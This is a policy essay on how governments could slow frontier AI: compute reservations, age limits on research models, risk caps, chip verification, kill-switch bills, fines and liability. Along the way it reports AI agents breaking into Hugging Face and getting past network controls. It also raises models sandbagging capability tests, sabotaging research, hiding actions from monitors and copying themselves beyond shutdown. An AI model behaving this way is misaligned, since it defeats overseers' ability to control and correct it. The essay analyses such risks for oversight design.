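The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Governments would use these tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The request does not specify when slowing would be necessary or how much slower development should be. This probably made it easier to sign for people who disagree on both questions, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

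Both companies endorsed the letter. In its endorsement, OpenAI accepted that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to slow it. The blogger thezvi reproduces the endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Companies have two reasons to ask a government for help with slowing development. The first is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company might prefer that everyone slow down but would lose ground by slowing alone. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The second reason is antitrust law. An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages competitors from cooperating on safety, and that this problem is most acute for a joint pause.

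In September, Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, though he knows the industry well.

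He asked every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments removing the legal obstacles. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also addressed an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and compares studying them then to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes companies could greatly reduce the danger if they used an extra year or two for that work.

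On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two would limit speed directly: a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one, and a power to block models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic had asked Congress for something weaker. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that the company had been promoting. The draft would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Neither document sets a numerical limit on how fast capabilities may grow.

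### Reserving shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project responded to the letter's question within about a week and proposed specific numbers. Its plan would start with a temporary pause, during which developers would use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A limit that could last for years would then replace the pause.

In one version, a developer would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. Suppose it has 100,000 identical chips and previously used half of them for research and training. Under the rule:

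- 70,000 chips would serve customers
- 25,000 would do published safety research
- 5,000 would be free for everything else, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research

A training run that used to take 60 days on 50,000 chips would take about 600 days on those 5,000, even if the developer did nothing else with them. The real slowdown would be smaller, because some safety research also makes models more capable. The group assumes this spillover is worth another 5% of the chips. The developer would then have the equivalent of 10,000 chips for improving its models, a fifth of what it had before. Its researchers would also choose their experiments more carefully, so progress would probably slow by less than four fifths.

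Auditors inside the company would check what the chips were being used for. They can tell fairly easily when chips are serving paying customers. Instead of asking them to separate safety research from capabilities research, the group would have them check whether the company has published the work, which is much simpler. A company that used its 25,000 safety chips to invent a better training method would pay for the whole experiment and then have to give the method to its competitors.

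Safety researchers get the most relevant results by working on a company's newest models and code, but the company will not let them use anything that a publication requirement would force it to reveal. The group would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as a model's design, and have auditors rule on requests to withhold more. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the arrangement worked. It wants governments and companies to try a share of 5% to 20% now.

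The law should also count operations rather than chips. If it counted chips, the developer would keep its fastest ones for research. If the 5,000 free chips were four times as fast as the others, they would provide about 17% of the company's computing power.

A more serious weakness is that a limit set as a percentage allows more research chips as the company grows. A developer that expanded from 100,000 chips to a million could use 50,000 for research, as many as it did before the rule. A legislature could prevent this by also setting an absolute maximum for research, though the largest companies would be hit hardest and would oppose it.

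Another drawback of fixed shares is that the AI Futures Project expects them to add most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. That time would be worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help with safety research. For example, if a rule doubles the length of every stage of development, a stage that would have taken 12 months gains 12 more, but a later stage that AI has shortened to two months gains only two.

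An authority could raise the required shares as models improved, but it would need a reliable measure of capability. The group suggests adding some secret tests to something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Companies might respond by training their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks, which may reveal hidden abilities. They could also use AI to search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

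### Allowing only older models to do research

Another limit would apply to the models a company uses for AI research rather than to its chips. Developers could use a model in this research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell new models immediately, so the public would have months of experience with each one before developers used it to build its successors.

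Auditors would have to determine the model's age and decide whether a task counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this by examining records of what each model did. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

A company could hide research among ordinary programming, since code for a training run and code for a billing system can look alike in a short extract. It could also use distillation to teach an old model to imitate a new one, then claim that the old model's age still counted. To prevent this, the law would have to restart the nine-month period whenever the developer changed the model's weights. That rule might discourage a company from repairing a safety flaw in the model its researchers relied on, so the law would need an exception for small repairs that auditors had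 approved.

The rule's effect depends on how quickly models improve. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months, so the rule puts its researchers three generations behind. If each generation makes research 10% faster, an assistant that old is about 25% less useful than the newest one. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the old assistant is only an eighth as useful. The rule therefore slows work most at high capability levels, when AI is doing much of the research. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up research much can also accept the rule, because if they are right, it will slow research very little.

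METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October, provides some evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research. It found that the performance of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving at roughly double the earlier rate, though the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Tech Trenches reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. On those figures, removing AI from the research altogether would cut progress from 2 to about 1.2 times the earlier rate, a 40% reduction. Nine-month-old models would still give some help, so the rule would slow progress by less than that today. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

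Amodei proposes a milder version of the same idea, and Anthropic has announced a much milder one for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wholly inadequate. As an optimistic case, he assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began rapidly improving itself. The table applies that assumption to all three waiting periods.

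| Rule | Wait for each new model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | 14 days | 84 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | 12 to 18 months |
| AI Futures Project's rule | 9 months | 4.5 years |

These totals are upper limits, because developers would continue their research with older models during each wait. Even so, 84 days is very little time to study six generations of AI.

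The voluntary rule also requires trusting Anthropic. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay does not say who checks the 14 days or whether anyone will publish a record of them. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, but Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could have legal consequences. That makes the delay more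 credible, though it does not show how long the work would have taken anyway.

### Capping the risk each company takes

Limits on chips and model age slow both safe and dangerous work. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the risk directly once assessors are ready. Several outside assessors with employee-like access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to AI permanently taking control from people. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and require the average to stay below a cap such as 1% a month.

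The assessors would have to anticipate failures of this kind, because nobody could correct the rules after one. They would consider the company's models and also its plans, such as what staff would do if a training run produced a much more capable system than expected.

The group illustrates the cap with three companies that develop AI for 18 months. During that time AI goes from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. If each company incurs a 1% risk each month, there are 3 × 18 = 54 chances for a catastrophe. The probability of at least one is:

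1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42

A cap that sounds low therefore allows a total risk of about 42%. The group chose these inputs as examples and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. In the same illustration, it puts the risk without a limit at 75%. It also acknowledges that its cap is high compared with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the possible harm is vastly greater than that of a plane crash.

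The total also depends on how many companies there are and how long development takes.

| Companies | Months | Total risk if each incurs 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17% |
| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 5 | 18 | 60% |
| 3 | 36 | 66% |

The last row shows a flaw in a monthly cap. If companies took twice as long but still used their full allowance every month, the total danger would increase. To keep the total at 42% over 36 months, the cap would have to fall to about 0.5%. A better law would set a total for all companies over the whole period and divide it among them.

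When the cap works well, it slows companies most at high capability levels, because the risk is greatest there. It also gives them a reason to reduce risk instead of just waiting. A company that caught a model sabotaging its research could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing the model or by switching to a slower design whose reasoning people can read. A rule on computing power would not reward either step.

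The cap is also the easiest limit to manipulate. A company could withhold awkward results from assessors, lobby for more sympathetic assessors, or make emergency plans that its managers would never follow. Officials who disliked a company could also press assessors for a high estimate. Nobody could prove that the estimate was biased, whereas an inspector who ignored 10,000 misused chips would leave much clearer evidence.

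Such estimates probably can't yet support legal decisions. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 5%. The average is 2%, so the company would have to stop. If the law used the median, 0.8%, the company could continue. A court reviewing the order couldn't test any of the three estimates against past AI takeovers, because there is no record of any. Aviation engineers, by contrast, can measure how often parts fail and study decades of accidents.

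The estimates could be useful even before anyone can defend them in court. A company with a high estimate could have to answer the assessor's specific objections, for example that nobody monitors a group of its agents, and an official could then order it to fix that problem. The order would be based on a problem an inspector can verify, and the estimate would help decide where to inspect first.

### Safety cases and capability thresholds

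OpenAI's September proposal would require safety cases before frontier training continues. An assessor could challenge each claim in a safety case separately, and the developer would not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If the argument depends on the model having no route to the live internet, testers can look for one, and finding it is a clear reason to stop the run.

OpenAI had already relied on such an argument when one of its agents got past its network controls in September. A written safety case helps only if someone thinks to challenge the assumption that is wrong. One advantage of the AI Futures Project's cap is that a good risk estimate would allow for assumptions nobody had challenged.

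Requiring safety cases also puts no fixed limit on speed. A developer that could produce a convincing argument every month could train a stronger model every month. The requirement would slow development only when evidence became hard to gather, most likely at high capability levels, where models are harder to understand and better at recognising tests. That is the right time to slow development, but the requirement will do so only if assessors reject weak arguments even when a company is in a hurry.

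Amodei proposes capability thresholds. An agency such as CAISSI would block a company from training or deploying a model above a threshold unless its safety had improved to match, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He prefers this to limits on computing power but suggests no values for the thresholds. His proposed risk assessments would cover the start of training and internal use as well as release.

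thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these assessments but doubts that a legislature could describe them precisely enough to stop a company from gaming them. He gives Anthropic as an example, because it wrote a separate compliance document for California's law alongside its own safety policy. The same difficulty applies to safety cases. A law can require a developer to address certain topics, but someone still has to judge whether the answers are honest.

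Some legislators want a capability limit that developers could not exceed, whatever safety argument they made. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Less capable AI could continue to improve under such a ban. But officials would need to recognise the forbidden level before a developer reached it, which would require the same capability tests as Amodei's thresholds.

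### Rivals abroad

The main objection to all these limits, as to a pause, is that foreign developers would not have to obey them. The most powerful AI might then come from a country with different safeguards and political aims.

The AI Futures Project replies, as it does for a pause, that Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal and that the United States could speed up again if necessary. It even thinks slowing down might lengthen the American lead. American companies cannot currently protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race ahead, China could steal the strongest systems soon after they are built. Companies that moved more slowly and improved their security might lose less to theft.

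This reply works better for some limits than for others. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, which is shorter than its nine-month rule. A Chinese developer using its newest model could therefore have a better research assistant than an American developer restricted to old ones. American companies would give up the advantage of a better model but keep others, such as more chips. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days fits within the lead, which he puts at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

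New American models would also remain on sale during those nine months. A foreign developer could distil one or use it for research on the day of release, while American developers were still waiting. Reserving 70% of chips for customers could help foreign developers in a similar way, because they could buy more of the models' output. Either limit would need strict controls on customers who appear to be collecting answers to train a rival model.

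Some people would slow only the release of new models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That would leave foreign developers with fewer model answers to copy. It would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which worries Amodei most.

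Restricting chip exports is another way to protect the lead, because a country with fewer advanced chips cannot train or run as much frontier AI. Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and take stronger action against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to limit China's remote use of data centres elsewhere, since a company that cannot import chips can rent them abroad. He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip exports.

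These measures make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, but harder to persuade China to slow down too. According to an opinion article in Observer, China has said it is concerned that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. A proposal that combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls gives Chinese officials good reason to think so. American negotiators could offer to relax some controls in return for limits they could verify, but Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement.

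### Checking compliance between countries

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The channel could help each side warn the other about escaped agents, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI or let either inspect the other's data centres.

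An international agreement on speed would need much stronger checks than a domestic law. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties should be enough inside the United States. Software could add further assurance. For example, a protected part of a chip can sign a statement about which program is running, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation followed the rules without revealing the data. To defeat these tools, a company would probably have to tamper physically with its own machines, and its employees might report the tampering.

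A government could order such tampering and punish anyone who revealed it. The group therefore thinks that countries would need verification built into hardware. One option is a network tap, which records the data passing between machines. Training a large model usually requires huge numbers of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much less traffic between them. Inspectors could also have data centres refitted so that the chips could run models but not train them.

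Neither method would work in every case. In network traffic, the practice answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning can look much like answers to customers. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know where the answers went, which might expose customers' private data or a company's methods. The group suggests using AI for some of this inspection, because an authority can erase an AI auditor's memory afterwards, but both countries would first have to trust the auditor.

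Hidden chips are another problem. Suppose a country declares a million chips and accepts the 70% and 25% shares, which leaves 50,000 for unrestricted research. If it has another 50,000 in a secret data centre, it has doubled its research capacity while hiding less than 5% of its chips. Strict limits make small amounts of cheating more valuable, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every advanced chip in the country.

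The necessary hardware still needs development, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to pay for that work before they have an agreement to enforce. It also wants them to act now to keep the number of untracked chips small. A chip is much easier to trace when it leaves the factory than after several resales.

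## Emergency orders and penalties

Licences and speed limits give officials weeks or years to act. In an emergency, such as an attack by AI agents on a hospital's computers, they may have only hours. An emergency order requires a developer to stop a specified activity at once, before anyone has established all the facts. For the order to work, the developer must be able to carry it out, and the penalty for disobeying must be worse for the developer than complying.

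### Acting within hours

Suppose an electricity company discovers at 2 a.m. that AI agents have entered its network, and traces them to a frontier developer's data centre. To stop them quickly, the government needs to have settled several things in advance:

- a trigger, meaning what must have happened, or be about to happen, before officials can act
- a named official who can sign the order, and a deputy
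- a set of orders that lawyers and engineers have already drafted
- a contact at the company who is on call and can stop systems without asking the chief executive
- a procedure that both sides have tested
- a rule for ending the order

The prepared orders should range from mild to severe, because the right choice depends on the danger. A developer can block particular users, cut off a model's internet access, reduce its computing power, suspend it for everyone or stop a training run. Blocking a few accounts may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a public model, but closing the public service would not stop agents that had escaped from an internal test. Any order should also require the company to keep the model's weights and logs for investigators.

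The contact needs records that link each agent to its actions, because nobody can switch off an agent they have not identified. OpenAI did not link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates similarly called a kill switch "not enough" and urged companies to monitor their models continuously, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*.

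### Three sets of powers

Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Two U.S. House bills and the EU's AI Act differ on these questions. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to trigger a kill switch to the Department of Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. Neither bill has become law.

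| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | An imminent catastrophic risk | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk |
| What officials can stop | Use of a model, by some users or all | Development, release or internal use | Supply on the EU market |
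| How long an order lasts | No stated limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit stated in the articles on these measures |
| Court review | Available at once | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | EU courts can review Commission decisions |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over AI that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must find that an incident has already occurred. An incident can be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, but some kinds of incident require no harm. For example, a model hiding an action from a monitoring system would qualify. Officials could therefore respond to this early warning sign if it appeared during ordinary use, but not if it appeared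 in a structured test.

Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident to Homeland Security. An official who relied on those reports might not learn of an attack until two weeks after it began, so the department would need a way for victims to report attacks directly.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act before any harm occurred, but only if it expected much worse harm, roughly what California defines as a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage). The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on preliminary evidence. The developer would normally have a chance to respond and fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding with reasons.

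The Hugging Face break-in might not have met either trigger. It began inside a test, which the Kill Switch Act excludes, and it caused no known harm as large as the FRONTIER Act requires. Commerce could have argued that the same agents might do far more harm next time, but that would have been a prediction. A better law would let officials order mild measures, such as cutting internet access, after a credible warning from a test, but require stronger evidence for a full shutdown.

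The European Commission has had enforcement powers, including the power to fine, since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make its promises binding. This is reasonable for a dispute that can be settled over several weeks, but it is too slow for the electricity company.

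A faster procedure took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the AI Act. If a model became dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule, officials would have to use the slower procedure. PPC Land reports that enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027.

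The Commission may also lack the people to act quickly. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. It cites a report by the group Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

### Models beyond the reach of an order

An order applies to a developer and, through it, to the computers the developer controls. The FRONTIER Act most clearly covers models used only by a company's own staff, because it names internal use and development. Commerce could issue an order to any frontier developer, regardless of tier, so the Act would cover even Birch, the hypothetical laboratory with no products or revenue.

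The Kill Switch Act is less clear. It covers a company only if the company sells access to a powerful system, but its definition of such a system does not mention customers, so Homeland Security could argue that an order to OpenAI may include its unreleased models. The Act would not cover Birch on any reading. The bill also does not list a power to stop training, but it lets the Secretary order "proportionate" action, and lawyers could dispute how much that includes.

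EU officials can probably do least about models that companies keep internal. According to SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, officials can restrict "making available on the market", which means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not customers pay. An internal model is not on the market, so officials cannot withdraw it from there.

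Copies that customers hold are a problem under all three laws. Under the U.S. House bill on frontier risk, an order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and worked with the developer on the forbidden activity. That could include a cloud company hosting the model. The order would also cover later versions of the suspended model and new models that imitate it, so the developer could not restart the same model under another name.

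None of this would clearly bind Cedar, the hypothetical company that downloaded another firm's open model and adapted it. Cedar runs its copy independently of the original developer. Because the weights were published, the developer could not remove the model from Cedar's computers, even if the Commission asked for a recall.

Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at Harvard, told Mother Jones he feared that within months models might steal their own code and run copies of themselves on other people's servers, where the proposed kill switches could not shut them down. This has not happened, and his timing is a guess, but officials should prepare by keeping lists of contacts at cloud companies and internet providers, which could disconnect the computers running the copies. Officials should also be ready to warn likely victims, who could then fix weaknesses in their systems to protect against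 copies that nobody had found.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

Casper also said in August that he knew of no public evidence of AI companies "doing anything equivalent to a fire drill". The closest evidence since then is OpenAI's September pause, which showed that a developer can stop a great deal of work. But OpenAI chose what to stop and had time to plan, so the pause did not test how fast its staff could carry out an unexpected order. Anthropic withdrew two models in June after the Commerce Department's order, but this showed only that a company could close a public service.

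A drill could measure more. An official would telephone the company without warning, name a model and record how long it took for the last copy to stop. Beforehand, an inspector could place a harmless test program on a server missing from the company's own inventory, to see whether staff found it. Large systems give engineers many chances to miss something. If a model runs in 200 separate groups of computers, and the shutdown works in each with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is:

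0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

The Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to shut down their systems and officials to verify that a company had obeyed an order, but it would not require drills. It also makes an exception for any "technical defect" that breaks the rules if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Under a literal reading, a company whose kill switch failed during an attack could avoid a penalty by repairing it three weeks later. Congress should limit the exception to defects that companies find in drills, which would give them a reason to look for defects. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section requires neither a shutdown mechanism nor drills.

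### Services that depend on the model

A sudden shutdown can hurt people who had nothing to do with the emergency. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that businesses could lose important workflows overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thought smaller firms were at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

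Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A company under an order would also have to notify its users as far as practicable. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce restrict particular people or uses. For example, an official could immediately stop agents from using software tools while letting hospitals use the model for another day to summarise records. This only works if someone already knows which hospitals use the model and what they use it for.

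Neither bill would compensate the developer or its customers for their losses. Alder, the established company in the earlier example, had $18 billion in revenue last year, or about $49 million a day. If all its sales depended on one model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $2.2 billion in revenue. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but courts seldom treat a temporary safety restriction as a taking.

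Fully compensating developers for losses from an emergency order would be a mistake, because taxpayers might have to pay a company whose carelessness caused the emergency, and officials might hesitate to act. But if the government never pays, it has less reason to avoid a hasty order. A reasonable rule would require the government to pay, up to a cap, only when a court or hearing found that the order lacked adequate evidence. Some of the money should go to customers, who had less control over the danger than the developer.

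### Courts and the misuse of emergency powers

A president could use an emergency power to punish a company for a political quarrel or to favour its competitors. Senator John Kennedy would avoid this by leaving the shutdown switch with the companies and giving no government access to it, FOX 13 Seattle reported. But a company loses money whenever it shuts down a popular model, so it may wait too long. Courts offer better protection against political abuse of the power, if they can act in time.

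Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington as soon as it received one. It would also have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and the request would fail automatically if the department did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force meanwhile. Since the bill sets no end date, the order might stay in force for years if the company lost.

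The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness. Its orders would expire, and the Commerce Department would have to lift one early if the danger had passed or the developer had met the stated conditions. But no court could block a provisional order except on a constitutional claim. The developer could request a hearing at the department, which would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but could choose the hearing officer.

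If Commerce let a provisional order expire instead of issuing a final one, the developer might never get an ordinary court review. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June lasted 18 days, and an order that long under this bill could begin and end before a judge considered the evidence. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days, but Commerce would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

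The newsletter Amuse on X argues that a small developer might not survive such a wait, because investors would leave and engineers would take other jobs. A better design would let the order take effect immediately but have it expire after about 10 days unless a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, found enough evidence to continue it. Judges know little about AI, but they can tell whether officials have produced any evidence, and governments that abuse emergency powers often have none.

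The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop a president from avoiding the safeguards by using another law for the same purpose. But officials could still cite foreign access as their reason and rely on export rules, as they did in the June order. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could also argue that Homeland Security had no authority to act on the same kind of danger, because the Kill Switch Act does not mention the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

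### Fines and the gains from delay

A company may ignore a rule if breaking it earns more than the penalty costs. The EU's maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the European Commission's *Article 101* sets out. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is:

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

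Suppose a required safeguard would delay that company's new model, costing it $200 million in profit per week, including profit from customers who moved to a competitor. Skipping the safeguard would then be profitable unless the chance of a maximum fine was at least the gain divided by the fine.

| Delay avoided | Gain | Chance of a maximum fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | $0.6 billion | 50% |
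| 6 weeks | $1.2 billion | 100% |
| 12 weeks | $2.4 billion | Not possible; the gain is twice the fine |

The $200 million is invented, and a real company would also consider its reputation, but the example shows why a fixed maximum fine works badly against a long breach. After six weeks, the company has nothing more to lose from the fine but keeps earning from the model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but doesn't set a rate for them.

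American lawmakers prefer daily penalties, which increase the longer a violation lasts. The next table shows the maximum penalty for the same company after a single violation lasting 12 weeks, or 84 days. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists the FRONTIER Act's rates per violation, so several violations at once would cost more.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | $1.2 billion |
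| FRONTIER Act, reporting, audits and verification | $1 million a day | $84 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million a day | $840 million |
| Kill Switch Act, ordinary duties | $2 million a day | $168 million |
| Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | $20 million a day | $1.68 billion |

None of these reaches the $2.4 billion gain. The penalty for defying an emergency order can also be smaller than the gain. If Alder spent half of its $49 million in daily revenue on running the model, it would still earn about $25 million a day by defying Homeland Security, more than the $20 million penalty. A law could prevent this by setting the penalty at a multiple of what the company earned from the violation.

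Governments can also threaten measures other than fines. Under both American bills, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a company that defied an order. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, so managers could not treat the penalty as a business expense. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market, which ends the profit from releasing it too early.

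A fine also deters only if companies expect to pay it. The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In its first year, the Commission opened several cases against large platforms and fined nobody, but he thinks the investigations alone made companies take the rules more seriously. Investigations may have the same effect on AI documents and tests, which companies can correct later. The comparison is weaker for a dangerous release, because a fine two years afterwards does not undo the harm.

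### Liability for harm

Fines go to the government, while liability law lets people who are harmed sue the company responsible and recover their losses. FOX 13 Seattle reported that the Kill Switch Act would hold developers legally responsible for harm, but the bill's text authorizes only penalties and government lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims.

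Liability can encourage safety without an official having to know which precaution is best. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The safeguard reduces the expected loss by $200 million, so a company liable for the accident would save money on average by installing it.

The incentive fails if the company cannot pay in full. A company with only $2 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by just $40 million (2% of $2 billion). It would save money by skipping the safeguard and going bankrupt if the accident happened. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The largest developers are worth far more than $2 billion, but an AI disaster could also cost far more than $10 billion. If a disaster killed millions of people, no payment could compensate them, and after a permanent AI takeover there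 might be no court to hear the case.

Victims may also struggle to prove who caused the harm. An attacker might combine two companies' models with an open one and then delete the records. Developers would usually hold the best evidence, so courts might need to presume that a developer was at fault if it didn't keep the logs the law required.

Under the FRONTIER Act, victims would have even less chance of recovering money from a licensed verifier. They could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

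Courts could make liability more effective by charging developers for near misses. If a small accident showed that a developer had taken a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, a court could add $100 million to the ordinary damages. The company would then pay for the risk before a disaster occurred, while it still had money. But the court would need a credible estimate of that probability, and a cap on each company's risk faces the same difficulty.

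Governments could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would have reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge careless companies more. But it would also cap its payout for a single disaster, and the public would still bear any loss above that cap.

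## Choosing among the options and getting them adopted

Few of these tools work alone. An emergency power is useless unless someone can recognise the emergency, and a speed limit needs auditors. Most proposals therefore combine several tools, and the main proposals fall into six packages. Once a government has chosen a package, it still has to get it through a legislature, despite companies with money to spend on lobbying against it. In the United States, the package also has to get past a president who opposes binding rules.

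### Six packages

Companies could regulate themselves under the voluntary White House accord. A government could build its own expertise before setting strict rules. It could license private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would, or have an agency approve each model. It could also limit how fast developers work, or join other countries in a long halt.

| Package | Who sees the work | Who understands it | Who decides | Who pays |
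|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation under the accord | The company and the auditor it hires | Mostly the company | The company | The company |
| Capacity first | The company; public testers if it agrees | A growing public staff | The company, until a stated danger triggers stricter rules | Taxpayers |
| Licensed private verification | The verifier; officials receive its reports | The verifier | The company, except in an emergency | The company |
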